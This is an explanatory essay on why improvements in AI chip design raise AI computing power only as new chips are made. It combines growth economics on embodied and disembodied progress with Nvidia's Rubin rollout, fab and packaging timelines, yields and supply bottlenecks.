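# Why better chip technology reaches AI only through newly made chips

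## Chips, factories and the ways AI can improve AI

AI chips are processors built to do very large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Developers use them to train and run AI systems, so the supply of these chips largely determines how fast AI can develop. Companies bring out better designs every year or two. But chips already in data centres keep their original circuits, so AI benefits from a better design only once factories make new chips with it.

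Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, launched its Rubin generation on 5 January 2026. NVIDIA (2026) claimed that, compared with the previous generation, Blackwell, Rubin would cut the cost of running a model by a factor of up to ten and the number of chips needed to train some kinds of model by a factor of four. These are the seller's own figures, but whatever the true gain, no data centre computed any faster on launch day, because the hardware was not yet shipping (ServeTheHome, 2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) that the chips had come back from the manufacturers and that customers would deploy them in the second half of the year. At the end of May, NVIDIA (2026) was still promising production shipments for the autumn, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public data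 on AI, found no Rubin sales in Nvidia's accounts for the quarter that ended in July. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia called this the fastest start in its history, but it was less than a fifth of the $107.6 billion that the company's data-centre business took in that quarter.

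### What a chip does and who makes it

The basic measure of a chip is the number of floating-point operations it performs per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. People in the field call the total computing power "compute". AI companies use it for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. The largest machines for this work have more than 100,000 AI chips, hardware costing billions of dollars, and power needs equal to those of a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

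Chips differ so much that simply counting them is not very useful. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database covering the five largest designers, instead measures them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which is good enough for much AI work) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

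The H100-equivalent is a crude measure, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because it is based on specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that over one year, the world's capacity grew 2.6 times by the 8-bit measure. Capacity for running AI agents, systems that work through long tasks step by step, grew 4.6 times on an index that includes memory and communication. The H100-equivalent can therefore understate how much better a new chip is for a particular job.

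Engineers at a chip designer such as Nvidia, Google or AMD first work out the chip's circuits. They use specialised software and build partly from reusable blocks that they can license from other firms, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They produce a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout in detail, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designer sends these files to a fab, the factory that builds the chip on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer.

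TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on toolmakers, most importantly ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that TSMC packages with the processor. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers, which in late 2025 were perhaps the memory makers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

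Each generation of a fab's manufacturing technology is a process node, which fabs sell under a name such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres. The number once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but now it is mostly a brand name. A smaller number means that the fab can fit more transistors (the switches that do the computing) into the same area, usually with less power for each operation. Designers lay out each chip for one node.

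A chip can improve because its designer arranged the circuits better or because the fab can make finer ones. Epoch AI names better architecture, denser transistors and support for less precise arithmetic as the main recent advances. Density comes from the fabs and their toolmakers, while the other two come largely from designers. Reducing precision further can add little, since the common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

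How long chips take to become "twice as good" also depends on the measure. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6 times a year since 2015, doubling roughly every year and a half. Performance per dollar takes about two and a half years to double, because chips have also become more expensive. Performance per watt takes about 2.7 years. For a company with plenty of money and a fixed electricity supply, performance per watt may matter most.

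### Stock and flow

A taxi firm owns 1,000 cars on 1 January. During the year it buys 200 and scraps 100, so it owns 1,100 on 31 December. The number of cars it owns is a stock, which has a value at any moment. Purchases and scrappings are flows, which have values only over a period, such as 200 purchases a year or 50 a quarter.

For AI chips the stock is the installed base, meaning all the AI chips in working use at a given moment, counted by their total computing power. The flow into it is new production, the computing power of the chips that companies make and install in a given period. Chips leave the installed base through retirement, when they fail, cost more to run than they earn, or give up their place to better ones. Hence:

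installed base at the end = installed base at the start + new production − retirements

The stock of a chip model can keep growing even as its sales fall. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that quarterly sales of Nvidia's H100 and its close relative the H200 peaked at about 790,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024, then fell by more than four-fifths to about 127,000 a year later. Adding up the quarters gives total sales of roughly 2.9 million by the end of September 2024 and 4.3 million by the end of September 2025, so the stock grew by almost half if no chips were retired.

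Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the working supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power chip designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

Figures like these come from sales, so they only approximate the two quantities just defined. Epoch AI's running total is somewhat larger than the true installed base because it may include delivered chips that have not yet been installed, and because it does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI thinks retirements have made little difference so far, since most of the stock consists of recent chips.

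Physical computing power is only part of what determines how much AI a data centre can deliver. The other part is software, and effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical computing power × efficiency of the software that runs on it

If a company has a million H100-equivalents and its researchers find a method that does the same job with half the operations, its effective compute doubles without any change to its chips. It can now do what would have taken two million H100s with the old software. Gains of this kind have been large. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the number of AI models a given set of chips can run has grown more than threefold a year over the past five years.

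Doubling either factor doubles the product. The first factor is the computing power of all the chips in use, including old ones. A chip design with twice the performance has no effect on this total when it is announced, and raises it only as chips of that design are made and put into use.

### Three feedback loops

If AI can do the research that improves AI, its output feeds back into its own development. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines, and called the result an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide this idea into three loops, according to what the AI improves. (Forethought is a research institute in Oxford that studies the impact of AI.)

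In the software feedback loop, AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use a finished model. These improvements produce more capable AI on the same chips, and that AI then finds further improvements. In the central case, AI automates all the research and engineering at a leading AI company.

In the chip-technology feedback loop, AI takes over the thinking work in the research departments of companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. It comes up with chips that do more operations per second, without any increase in the number of factories. Data centres install these chips and use the added computing power to train better AI or run more of it. That AI then works on the next improvement.

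AI can also raise the number of chips through the chip-production feedback loop. Robots do physical work in this loop, and in the full version they mine the raw materials, build the fabs and operate them. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots, which build more fabs.

Forethought expects the software loop to have the shortest delays and chip production the longest. It is easy to run the two hardware loops together, and 80,000 Hours does so when it describes a single one, in which AI's earnings pay for more chips and innovation makes each of them more powerful. For the total this hardly matters, since a million chips of double performance add exactly as much computing power as two million of the old kind:

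new production = number of chips installed × computing power of each

In practice both terms tend to change at the same time. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. A factor of 1.65 came from shipping more chips, and the remaining factor of about 1.2 came from a shift towards more powerful ones.

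The two terms have different causes. Making more chips takes more wafers and memory, and eventually more fabs, while making better chips takes research and can often be done in existing factories. Sufficiently capable AI may do that research very quickly, but the result is a set of files, which can't compute anything until a fab has made chips from them. Forethought notes that a fab can often start on a new design without delay. An advance in lithography takes longer because ASML has to build the improved machine and a fab has to fit it into its production line before the first better chip appears. In both cases, the improvement arrives only as new chips are made, just as an increase in quantity does.

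The time a chip improvement takes to reach working AI affects how soon any acceleration would appear in a feedback loop that depends on it. Forethought treats whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate at all as a separate question. The answer depends on how much better chips get for each doubling of research effort, which manufacturing time doesn't change.

The wait has two parts. The pipeline delay is the time between working out an improvement and having the first chips that use it running in a data centre. The turnover lag is the further time those chips take to become a large part of the installed base. By late October 2026, Rubin had come through the pipeline delay and was at the very beginning of the turnover lag.

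## Progress built into new chips and progress that reaches every chip

A new chip generation such as Rubin must go through both the pipeline delay and the turnover lag before it adds much to the world's computing power. Better software can skip the turnover lag because it runs on chips that companies already own. Economists drew this distinction for machines in general around 1960. They call progress embodied when it exists only in equipment made after the invention, and disembodied when it raises the output of equipment already in use. In *The "Embodiment" Controversy*, Hercowitz distinguishes the two by investment, which only embodied progress needs in order to affect output.

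Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, describe an example of each kind of progress. The owners of Lawrence No. 2, an American cotton mill, added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856, yet output per hour rose by 2.3% a year, or nearly 60% over the two decades, because the workers learned to get more out of the same machines. The diesel locomotive arrived in the United States in 1925, but railways gained nothing from it until they bought one. Diesels did not make up half of the locomotives in use until around 1951.

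### Solow's two models

The economist Robert Solow built a model of each kind. His 1957 paper gave economists their standard method for measuring technological progress, which starts from this equation:

y = z × F(k, l)

Here y is output, k is capital (machines and buildings), l is labour, z is the state of technology, and F is the rule that turns capital and labour into output. If z rises by 1%, every machine produces 1% more, including the oldest one in the factory.

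Solow soon found this unrealistic. In 1960 he wrote, "It is as if all technical progress were something like time-and-motion study", the practice of watching people work in order to organise them better. In *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"* (2001), he gave the example of the jet engine. The engineers' work did not raise productivity until airlines bought jets.

So in the 1960 model Solow dropped z and moved all progress into the purchase of new equipment:

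change in k = q × i − δ × k

In each period, i is the amount invested and δ (delta) is the share of the capital stock that wears out. The new term, q, measures how much effective equipment a unit of money buys. When q rises, only the equipment bought from then on is better. A machine bought in 1950 counts at the 1950 value of q for the rest of its life, less wear. If investment stops, i is zero and progress in q has no effect on the capital stock.

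This equation is the same whether machines get better or cheaper. Solow compares an economy that makes the same machine with less and less labour to one that makes ever better machines with the same labour, and finds that nobody could use the totals and price indexes to tell which was which. Economists therefore often use the broader name "investment-specific" progress, which covers both. The same holds for AI chips as long as money is the limit, since doubling a chip's performance at the same price and halving its price at the same performance both double the performance a dollar buys.

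This also gives economists a way to measure q. If equipment of a given quality keeps getting cheaper relative to consumer goods, q must be rising. In the United States, that relative price fell by about 4% a year after the Second World War. *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) separates the contributions of the two kinds of progress to postwar American growth and attributes most of that growth to the investment-specific kind.

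Greenwood and Jovanovic repeat the exercise with a production function that contains both z and q. In steady growth,

growth of output = (growth of z + 0.17 × growth of q) ÷ 0.70

Equipment earns 17% of income and buildings earn 13%, which leaves 70% for labour. The formula divides by this labour share, 0.70, to account for the extra capital that extra output funds. With q growing at 4% a year and z at 0.38%, output grows by about 1.5% a year. The formula has no term for growth in hours worked, so this is in effect growth in productivity. Greenwood and Jovanovic attribute 63% of this growth to better equipment and 35% to neutral progress, their term for progress that improves everything equally.

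Other economists dispute how to do this accounting. Oulton (2004), in *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, a Bank of England working paper, argues that on the technology side the 1997 model is a special case of the growth accounting associated with Dale Jorgenson. The price method also assumes competitive markets. When there are few sellers, as with AI chips, a price may fall because the profit margin shrank, not because the product improved. The 63% is therefore uncertain. But the dispute is only about how much each kind of progress contributed. Airlines still have to buy a jet engine to benefit from it, while they can adopt a better work routine without buying anything.

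### The same distinction for AI chips

Both kinds of progress matter for AI, so a description of it needs a piece of each model:

AI labour = installed base × software

change in installed base = chip quality × spending − depreciation

AI labour is the amount of work that AI systems can do, assumed for simplicity to be proportional to effective compute. Software is the efficiency of the programs and models that run on the chips, and it corresponds to z. Chip quality is the computing power that a dollar buys, and it corresponds to Solow's q. Spending multiplied by chip quality gives new production. Depreciation is the computing power that leaves the installed base in the period.

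Better software makes all of a company's chips more productive, but better chip technology improves only the chips made afterward. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents, loses none, and spends enough to add 50,000 a month. If its researchers double the efficiency of its software, its effective compute doubles as soon as the new version is running. If chip designers instead double the quality of new chips, the same spending adds 100,000 H100-equivalents a month. After the first month the company has 1.1 million, which is less than 5% more than the 1.05 million it would otherwise have had.

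Doubling the quality of software therefore raises the level of AI labour, while doubling chip quality makes it grow faster. Better chips take longer to change the total when few new chips are added relative to the existing stock.

Chips that a company buys next year will run all the software it has developed by then, so software gains carry over to new hardware. Better chip designs don't improve chips that have already been made. A company that can't afford or obtain new chips therefore gains nothing from better designs, though better software still helps it.

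### Why some economists thought it mattered little

Edmund Phelps gave one reason to doubt that the distinction matters much. In *The New View of Investment* (1962), he analysed a growth model with both kinds of progress and found that long-run growth depends on how fast technology improves but not on which kind of progress it is.

The performance per dollar of new chips has been doubling about every two and a half years, which is roughly 32% a year. Suppose that this continues and that spending stays flat. Each year's purchases then contain 32% more computing power than the previous year's. The installed base is what remains of all past purchases, so after a while it also grows by 32% a year. Because it always includes older chips, it lags behind a stock made up entirely of the latest ones, but by a constant proportion. Software that improves by 32% a year on a fixed set of chips produces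 the same growth in AI labour.

Solow conceded much the same about his own idea, saying that embodiment "seemed to cut no empirical ice at all". Embodiment works through changes in the average age of equipment, which hardly moves when growth is steady. In the decades after he proposed it, only a few economists thought they had found the effect in the data.

In 1964, Edward Denison calculated that a one-year change in the average age of American capital would hardly affect output. He concluded that it matters little for policy whether progress is built into new capital. Greenwood and Jovanovic reply that this misses the point, because models with different sources of growth call for different policies.

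Denison's argument also depends on numbers that look very different for AI chips, whose age matters much more than that of American capital as a whole. On Greenwood and Jovanovic's figures, equipment improves by 4% a year and earns 17% of income, so making all equipment a year newer gives a one-time increase in output of about 0.7%. If every AI chip in use had come from one year later, for the same money, the installed base would be about 32% larger. AI labour would also be about 32% larger, because it rises one for one with the installed base.

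Phelps's argument holds for chips, but only in the long run. *Reply* (1964), an answer to the economist R. C. O. Matthews's comment on Phelps's paper, covers the transition. If a country starts saving and investing a larger share of its income, output on the new growth path rises by the same amount whether progress is embodied or disembodied. But the economy normally reaches that path faster when progress is embodied, because new machines keep getting better and the old stock soon contributes little to output.

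That result concerns a change in saving. When progress itself speeds up, embodied progress takes effect more slowly. If software has been improving by 32% a year and that rate suddenly doubles, AI labour grows faster immediately. If the rate doubles for chip quality instead, the chips on sale the next day are hardly better than they would have been, and they add little to a large stock, so at first neither the amount of AI labour nor its growth rate changes. Growth then rises gradually towards its new rate, and by the time it gets there, AI labour is below the level it would have reached if software had sped up instead.

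Greenwood and Jovanovic simulate an adjustment of this kind for the whole economy. To represent the arrival of information technology, they raise the growth of q from 3.5% to 5% a year. Productivity stalls and takes about 30 years to return to the level it would have reached without the new technology. Much of this comes from two additions to Solow's model. Users have to learn each new technology, and it takes about 25 years for half of them to adopt it. Removing the learning makes productivity recover ten years sooner, and removing the slow adoption makes the slowdown much weaker. Hornstein and Krusell also find that faster improvement of equipment can temporarily lower measured productivity, partly because of learning and partly because statistics miss some of the gain in quality.

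The 30-year figure is a poor guide to AI, because Greenwood and Jovanovic assumed the pace of adoption, and AI companies buy new chips far faster than railways bought diesels. But the simulation does show that a technology can improve faster for some time before output grows faster. An intelligence explosion would be a speed-up in progress, so the adjustment period is the part of the theory that matters for it.

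### Hard cases

Some improvements are hard to classify. One test is to imagine that nobody ever buys another AI chip. If the improvement would still raise AI labour, it is disembodied.

Better kernels and compilers are disembodied progress because they help old chips do more useful work. A kernel here is a short program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for the chip. Chips rarely reach their peak rate because their circuits spend part of the time waiting for data, and engineers can rewrite a kernel to cut the waiting. In the equations, this improvement belongs under software, since H100-equivalents are based on peak rates, which don't change.

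No kernel can push a chip past its peak rate, and one tuned for a particular generation may do nothing for another, so an update may reach only part of the installed base. Some of the benefit of a new generation also comes from tuning after the chips arrive, as at Lawrence No. 2. Similarly, a study of 2,000 firms that Greenwood and Jovanovic cite found that learning raises a plant's productivity by 15% over its first fourteen years.

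The benefit of a low-precision number format is mostly embodied in new chips. If a model can work with 4-bit numbers, a chip with circuits for 4-bit arithmetic can do more operations per second than one that only handles 8 bits. Nobody can add such circuits to a finished chip. Software can still let an older chip store the numbers in 4 bits and expand them before multiplying, which saves memory and the time spent moving data but doesn't provide the faster arithmetic.

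Researchers can copy an algorithm designed around a new chip to any other chip, but it may run well only if a large part of the model fits into the new chip's bigger memory. On older chips, it may be no better than the method it replaces. In that case, its benefit spreads only as fast as the new chips do, so in practice it is embodied progress. Forethought places algorithms of this type among the slowest software improvements and thinks they are a smaller source of progress than new training runs and improvements to finished models. If that is right, the general rule still mostly holds despite this exception.

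Data-centre operators can sometimes fit faster networking to chips they already have, which engineers call retrofitting. Large jobs run on many chips that often have to wait for each other's results, so faster links get more work out of the same processors. The operator has to buy switches and cables, so this progress is embodied in the network but disembodied with respect to the chips. Solow accepted that embodiment can become unimportant if owners can cheaply retrofit much of the new technology to old equipment, and he had heard that chemical engineers design much of their technology to be retrofitted. The scope is narrower for AI chips. An operator can replace the network between the chips, but each chip's own connections still limit how fast data gets in and out, and its circuits stay the same.

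### How soon software arrives

Many software gains are clearly disembodied but still take time, because developers have to train a new model to get them. A better training algorithm, for example, doesn't improve existing models. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and considers this the main delay in the software feedback loop.

This delay differs from the turnover lag. Nothing improves during the training run, and the company has to set aside some of its chips for it. But once the model is finished, the company can copy it to every chip that can run it. It doesn't have to wait for the model to build up a share of the stock, as it would with a new chip.

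Training time can delay the gains from better chips as well as from better software. A company can use better chips to run more copies of an existing model as soon as they are installed, but training a better model on them takes months more. Forethought therefore adds up the delays when software and chip technology improve together: months to train, months to bring the new technology into the factories, and many months to print the chips.

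Developers can make some software gains without a full training run, by adjusting a finished model with a little further training or giving it better instructions and tools. Forethought thinks developers could implement and test some of these changes within a day, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected improvements of this kind help as much as 5 to 30 times more effective compute. It expects such improvements to run out eventually, after which the time needed to train new models would limit the speed of progress.

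The claim that software improvements apply at once is true of a better kernel or a better way to use a finished model, apart from the time needed for testing. A better training method takes about three months to apply, and an algorithm that depends on new circuits or more memory can't be applied at once.

A better algorithm that is kept secret improves only the chips its developer controls. OpenAI had an estimated 10% to 15% of the working supply of chips at the end of 2025. If it had found a better algorithm then and kept it secret, all the other chips would have run as before until someone else found the algorithm too.

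## Where the time goes between a chip design and a working chip

A better training method takes about three months to turn into a better model, but a better chip design takes much longer to turn into a working chip. Jensen Huang confirmed in August 2025 that TSMC was already making Rubin chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*. Production shipments began a year later, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026; Nvidia's financial year runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar). Nvidia's engineers must have started designing the chip long before August 2025, so Rubin took well over a year to get from design to shipment.

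### Design, test chips and corrections

While designing a chip, engineers run simulations to check that it will work as intended, a process called verification. This is a large part of the work because faults are expensive to fix once the chip has been made. A common rule of thumb is that a large new processor takes about two years to design and verify, though companies rarely publish their schedules. Revising an existing chip takes less time.

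The designer then releases the layout files to the fab, a step called tape-out. The fab spends weeks turning the files into masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.

The first wafers of a new design are for testing. Engineers measure how fast the chips run, how much power they draw, and what share of them work (the yield). If they find a fault, they change the layout, order new masks and have the fab process more wafers, which can take months. Fabs often hold back some half-finished wafers, so that fixing a fault in the upper layers of wiring takes only weeks. In August 2024, for example, Nvidia told investors that it had changed one of the masks for its Blackwell chip to improve the yield.

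Customers need samples too, because they have to check that the new hardware works with their own systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* reports that Nvidia shipped the first Rubin samples in late February 2026. That was about six months after Huang said the chips were in the fab. Production shipments followed a little over five months after the samples.

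### From blank wafer to running server

A fab builds chips in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer, prints a pattern, etches away some material and adds more. A leading-edge wafer goes through thousands of steps, which takes about three months or more. More machines let a fab process more wafers at once, but they do little to speed up a single wafer, because each layer has to be built on the one below.

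Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer takes about ten weeks to become a shipped AI chip, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. In the first one to four weeks, workers test the wafer and cut it into pieces called dies. TSMC then packages the dies by mounting them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks. Epoch AI took these assumptions from industry publications for a model of the supply chain, and the true figures will differ from chip to chip.

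Memory makers can produce HBM while TSMC processes the wafers, but packaging can't start until both are ready. A packaging mistake can ruin a good die along with its memory.

The chips then go into servers. Nvidia's customers mostly buy its leading chips in racks of 72. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA confirms Rubin chips already in fab*, factories were building about 1,000 of these racks a week in August 2025, or about 72,000 chips. The factories had switched from one version of the Blackwell rack to the next in late July and early August. The switch was easy because the two versions have the same architecture and take up the same space.

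A completely new rack is harder and can delay a chip that is otherwise ready. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted rumours that Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Huang said production of the current racks was on track but did not address the rumours.

The last stage is installation. The largest cloud companies got Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the first Blackwell racks, according to Nvidia figures reported by Tom's Hardware. A month is enough only if a building with power and cooling is ready. On Nvidia's August call, Huang said that companies often have to secure land, power and the building shell two or three years ahead.

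For another batch of an existing chip, these stages take about half a year: three months in the fab, ten weeks from the finished wafer to the shipped chip, and a month to install it, plus the time to assemble the racks. A new chip has to go through the fab and packaging at least twice, first for samples and then for production. Two passes take about a year, which roughly matches Rubin's dates.

### Which stages can overlap

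Companies can save a lot of time by starting a stage before they know the previous one has succeeded. If Epoch AI's figure of ten weeks is right for Rubin, the chips that shipped in early August came from wafers that TSMC finished in late May. If processing took three months, TSMC would have started those wafers in late February, around when customers received their first samples. Nvidia therefore probably committed to production before its customers had finished testing. If they had found a serious fault, Nvidia might have had to throw away months of output.

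Data centre construction can overlap with nearly every other step. A company can plan a data centre years before it knows exactly which chips will go into it, as long as it knows roughly how much power and cooling they will need. Memory makers, rack builders and programmers can also work while the fab is making the chips. Nvidia's inventory of parts and unsold products had grown to $32 billion by the end of July 2026 as the company prepared for the Rubin launch.

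Other stages have to happen in order. Engineers can't correct a fault until they have a chip to test, and TSMC can't package a die that it hasn't finished. When all the preparation has gone well, these steps set the minimum time between a design and a working chip.

Finished chips may also wait for reasons unrelated to engineering. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once the US government allowed it.

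### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The dates for Nvidia's last three generations look similar at first. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, came before Blackwell.

| Generation | Launch | First production shipments | Early sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | March 2022 | by October 2022 | much higher than those of the older A100 by January 2023 |
| Blackwell (B200) | March 2024 | late 2024 | $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about 33% of data-centre revenue |
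| Rubin | January 2026 | August 2026 | nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 19% of data-centre revenue |

Epoch AI compiled the Hopper and Blackwell shipment and sales figures from Nvidia's statements to investors. In all three cases, the first shipments came about seven to nine months after launch.

That number is a poor measure of the pipeline delay, because Nvidia chooses when to launch a chip. It launched Rubin more than four months after confirming that the chips were in the fab. On 16 November 2026 it announced a different Rubin chip for scientific simulations, which it doesn't expect to be available until 2028, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). This chip will seem to take much longer than the others if the delay is measured from the announcement, but Nvidia may have announced it at an earlier stage.

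First shipments are more informative, but they are only the start of volume production. Nvidia planned to ship the first Rubin systems in the third quarter of 2026, raise volume in the fourth, and keep increasing it through the first half of 2027, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*. So far the plan has held. In August, Nvidia forecast that Rubin would bring in about 20% of data-centre revenue in its first quarter, and the actual share was almost that high.

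Rubin's first quarter of sales was nearly twice as large as Blackwell's $11 billion, but it was a smaller share of the total because Nvidia's data-centre business had roughly tripled in the meantime. A new generation can still take over sales quickly. In a single quarter, Blackwell went from about a third of data-centre revenue to nearly 70% of data-centre computing revenue, a slightly narrower category.

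Older chips keep selling after a new generation arrives. Sales of the H100 and H200 rose again in the quarter after Blackwell reached 70%. Hopper brought in about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, its thirteenth on the market, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's results. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China, Observer reports. Some newly made chips therefore still use a design that went on sale in 2022.

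### Yearly releases and the length of the pipeline

Nvidia aims to release a new product every year. It would be a mistake to conclude that an improvement takes a year to get from an engineer's desk to a data centre. A university where a degree takes three years still has graduates every summer, because it teaches three year groups at once. Chip designers do the same with generations:

generations in progress = pipeline delay ÷ time between releases

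If a company releases a chip every year and the pipeline delay is three years, it has three generations in progress at any time. In August 2025, Nvidia's suppliers were building racks for Blackwell Ultra (B300), the second version of Blackwell, while TSMC was already making Rubin chips. Nvidia must also have been working on Rubin's successor.

A longer pipeline does not necessarily slow releases. If the pipeline grew from three years to four, Nvidia could still release a chip every year by working on four generations at once, but the ideas in each chip would be a year older.

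The interval between releases can still lengthen the wait for a particular improvement. Engineers have to set a deadline for adding ideas to a design so that they can finish verifying it. An idea that comes a week too late has to wait for the next design. With one deadline a year and ideas arriving at random times, the average wait is six months, on top of the pipeline delay.

Nvidia releases a new product nearly every year, but some are fairly small revisions, and completely new generations have come about every two years. The H100 shipped in late 2022 and the B200 in late 2024. Blackwell Ultra, a revision with more memory, followed in mid-2025, and then Rubin in August 2026.

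### Four kinds of improvement

How long an improvement takes depends on where in this chain it begins. According to Forethought, new chip designs are the fastest, advances from toolmakers such as ASML take longer, and basic materials science can take the longest.

**A new design on an existing node** needs no new factory equipment. Forethought claims that a fab can often start printing one without delay, and the industry's dates support this. But the test chips, corrections and production run still take about a year after that, as they did for Rubin, and the design work comes before printing starts. A modest revision is faster because engineers can reuse most of the old chip, its rack and its software. Blackwell Ultra, one such revision, made up about two-thirds of Blackwell sales by the quarter to October 2025, a few months after it first shipped.

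**A new node in an existing fab** takes longer, because the fab has to develop the process, install some new machines and raise the yield, and designers have to lay out their chips again. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC completed about 72,000 wafers on its 3-nanometre node in the first quarter of 2024 and about 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But Nvidia made both versions of Blackwell on the older 5-nanometre family. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expected Rubin to be the first generation on 3 nanometres. On that basis, Nvidia's main AI chip began shipping on the node more than two years after TSMC was making 3-nanometre wafers in large numbers.

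One reason to wait is that AI chips are very large, and a young node has many defects. If defects fall on a wafer at random, a standard approximation for the yield is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where e is about 2.718, D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose a new node has 0.2 defects per square centimetre. A phone chip of one square centimetre then has a yield of 82%, while an AI chip of eight square centimetres has a yield of only 20%. If the fab gets the defects down to 0.05, the phone chip improves to 95% and the AI chip to 67%. Designers can rescue many faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, so real losses are smaller than this. But phone makers can still use a new node profitably before AI companies can.

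**A new lithography machine** adds stages before a new node is ready. A fab usually has to order one of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines a year or more ahead, setting it up takes months, and engineers then have to develop a process that uses it. Forethought allows months for bringing new technology into chip factories, which seems reasonable for an upgrade to machines that a fab already has. For a new type of machine, the whole path to a finished AI chip probably takes several years.

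**A new material** has to go through the most stages. Researchers have to show that it works in a single transistor, then that a fab can apply it evenly to billions of them without contaminating its other processes, and that the chips last for years. The material usually enters production as part of a new node, so it also goes through all the stages of a node's development. Intel announced a better insulating material for its transistors in 2003 and sold the first processors that used it in 2007, four years later, not counting the research before the announcement. Forethought thinks materials science contributes less to progress in chips than chip design and ASML's research do. If so, the long delays for new materials hold back only a small part of that progress.

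If AI takes over chip research, its first results will therefore probably be better designs for existing nodes. Forethought expects a developer in a hurry to turn to these designs once the quick software gains run out, and to leave improvements that require refitting a fab until later.

### What holds up output

Once a new chip works, shortages in the supply chain limit how many copies companies can make, but have less effect on when the first ones arrive. Nvidia got its first Rubin systems out in August 2026, but told investors that sales to the largest cloud companies would pick up again only as the supply of Rubin grew.

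In 2025, packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method for AI chips, according to Epoch AI. They used only about 12% of the advanced processor dies. To make many more AI chips, they needed TSMC to build more packaging lines and the memory makers to produce more HBM.

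TSMC expanded its packaging capacity quickly, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to the industry reports that Epoch AI uses. The figure in those reports for the end of 2026 is 90,000–110,000. Memory was harder to get. In December 2025, a Micron executive quoted by Epoch AI called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry.

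Dean predicted in April 2025 that packaging and HBM would limit growth in AI chip production, measured by chip area, to about 1.65 times a year through 2027. He thought a shortage of processor wafers was very unlikely in that period. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre production in 2023, so even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% by 2027.

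Dean was right about packaging and memory, but he seems to have been wrong about wafers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei: "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." A Broadcom executive also said that TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity, although it would keep expanding into 2027.

Wafers can run short even though AI chips use a small share of them, because other customers, such as the makers of phone chips, want them too. Fabs also have little reason to keep expensive machines idle in case AI companies need them. The 12% is an average for 2025 across more than one node. Rubin's move to 3 nanometres would put more of the demand on a single node, which may be short of capacity even if another is not.

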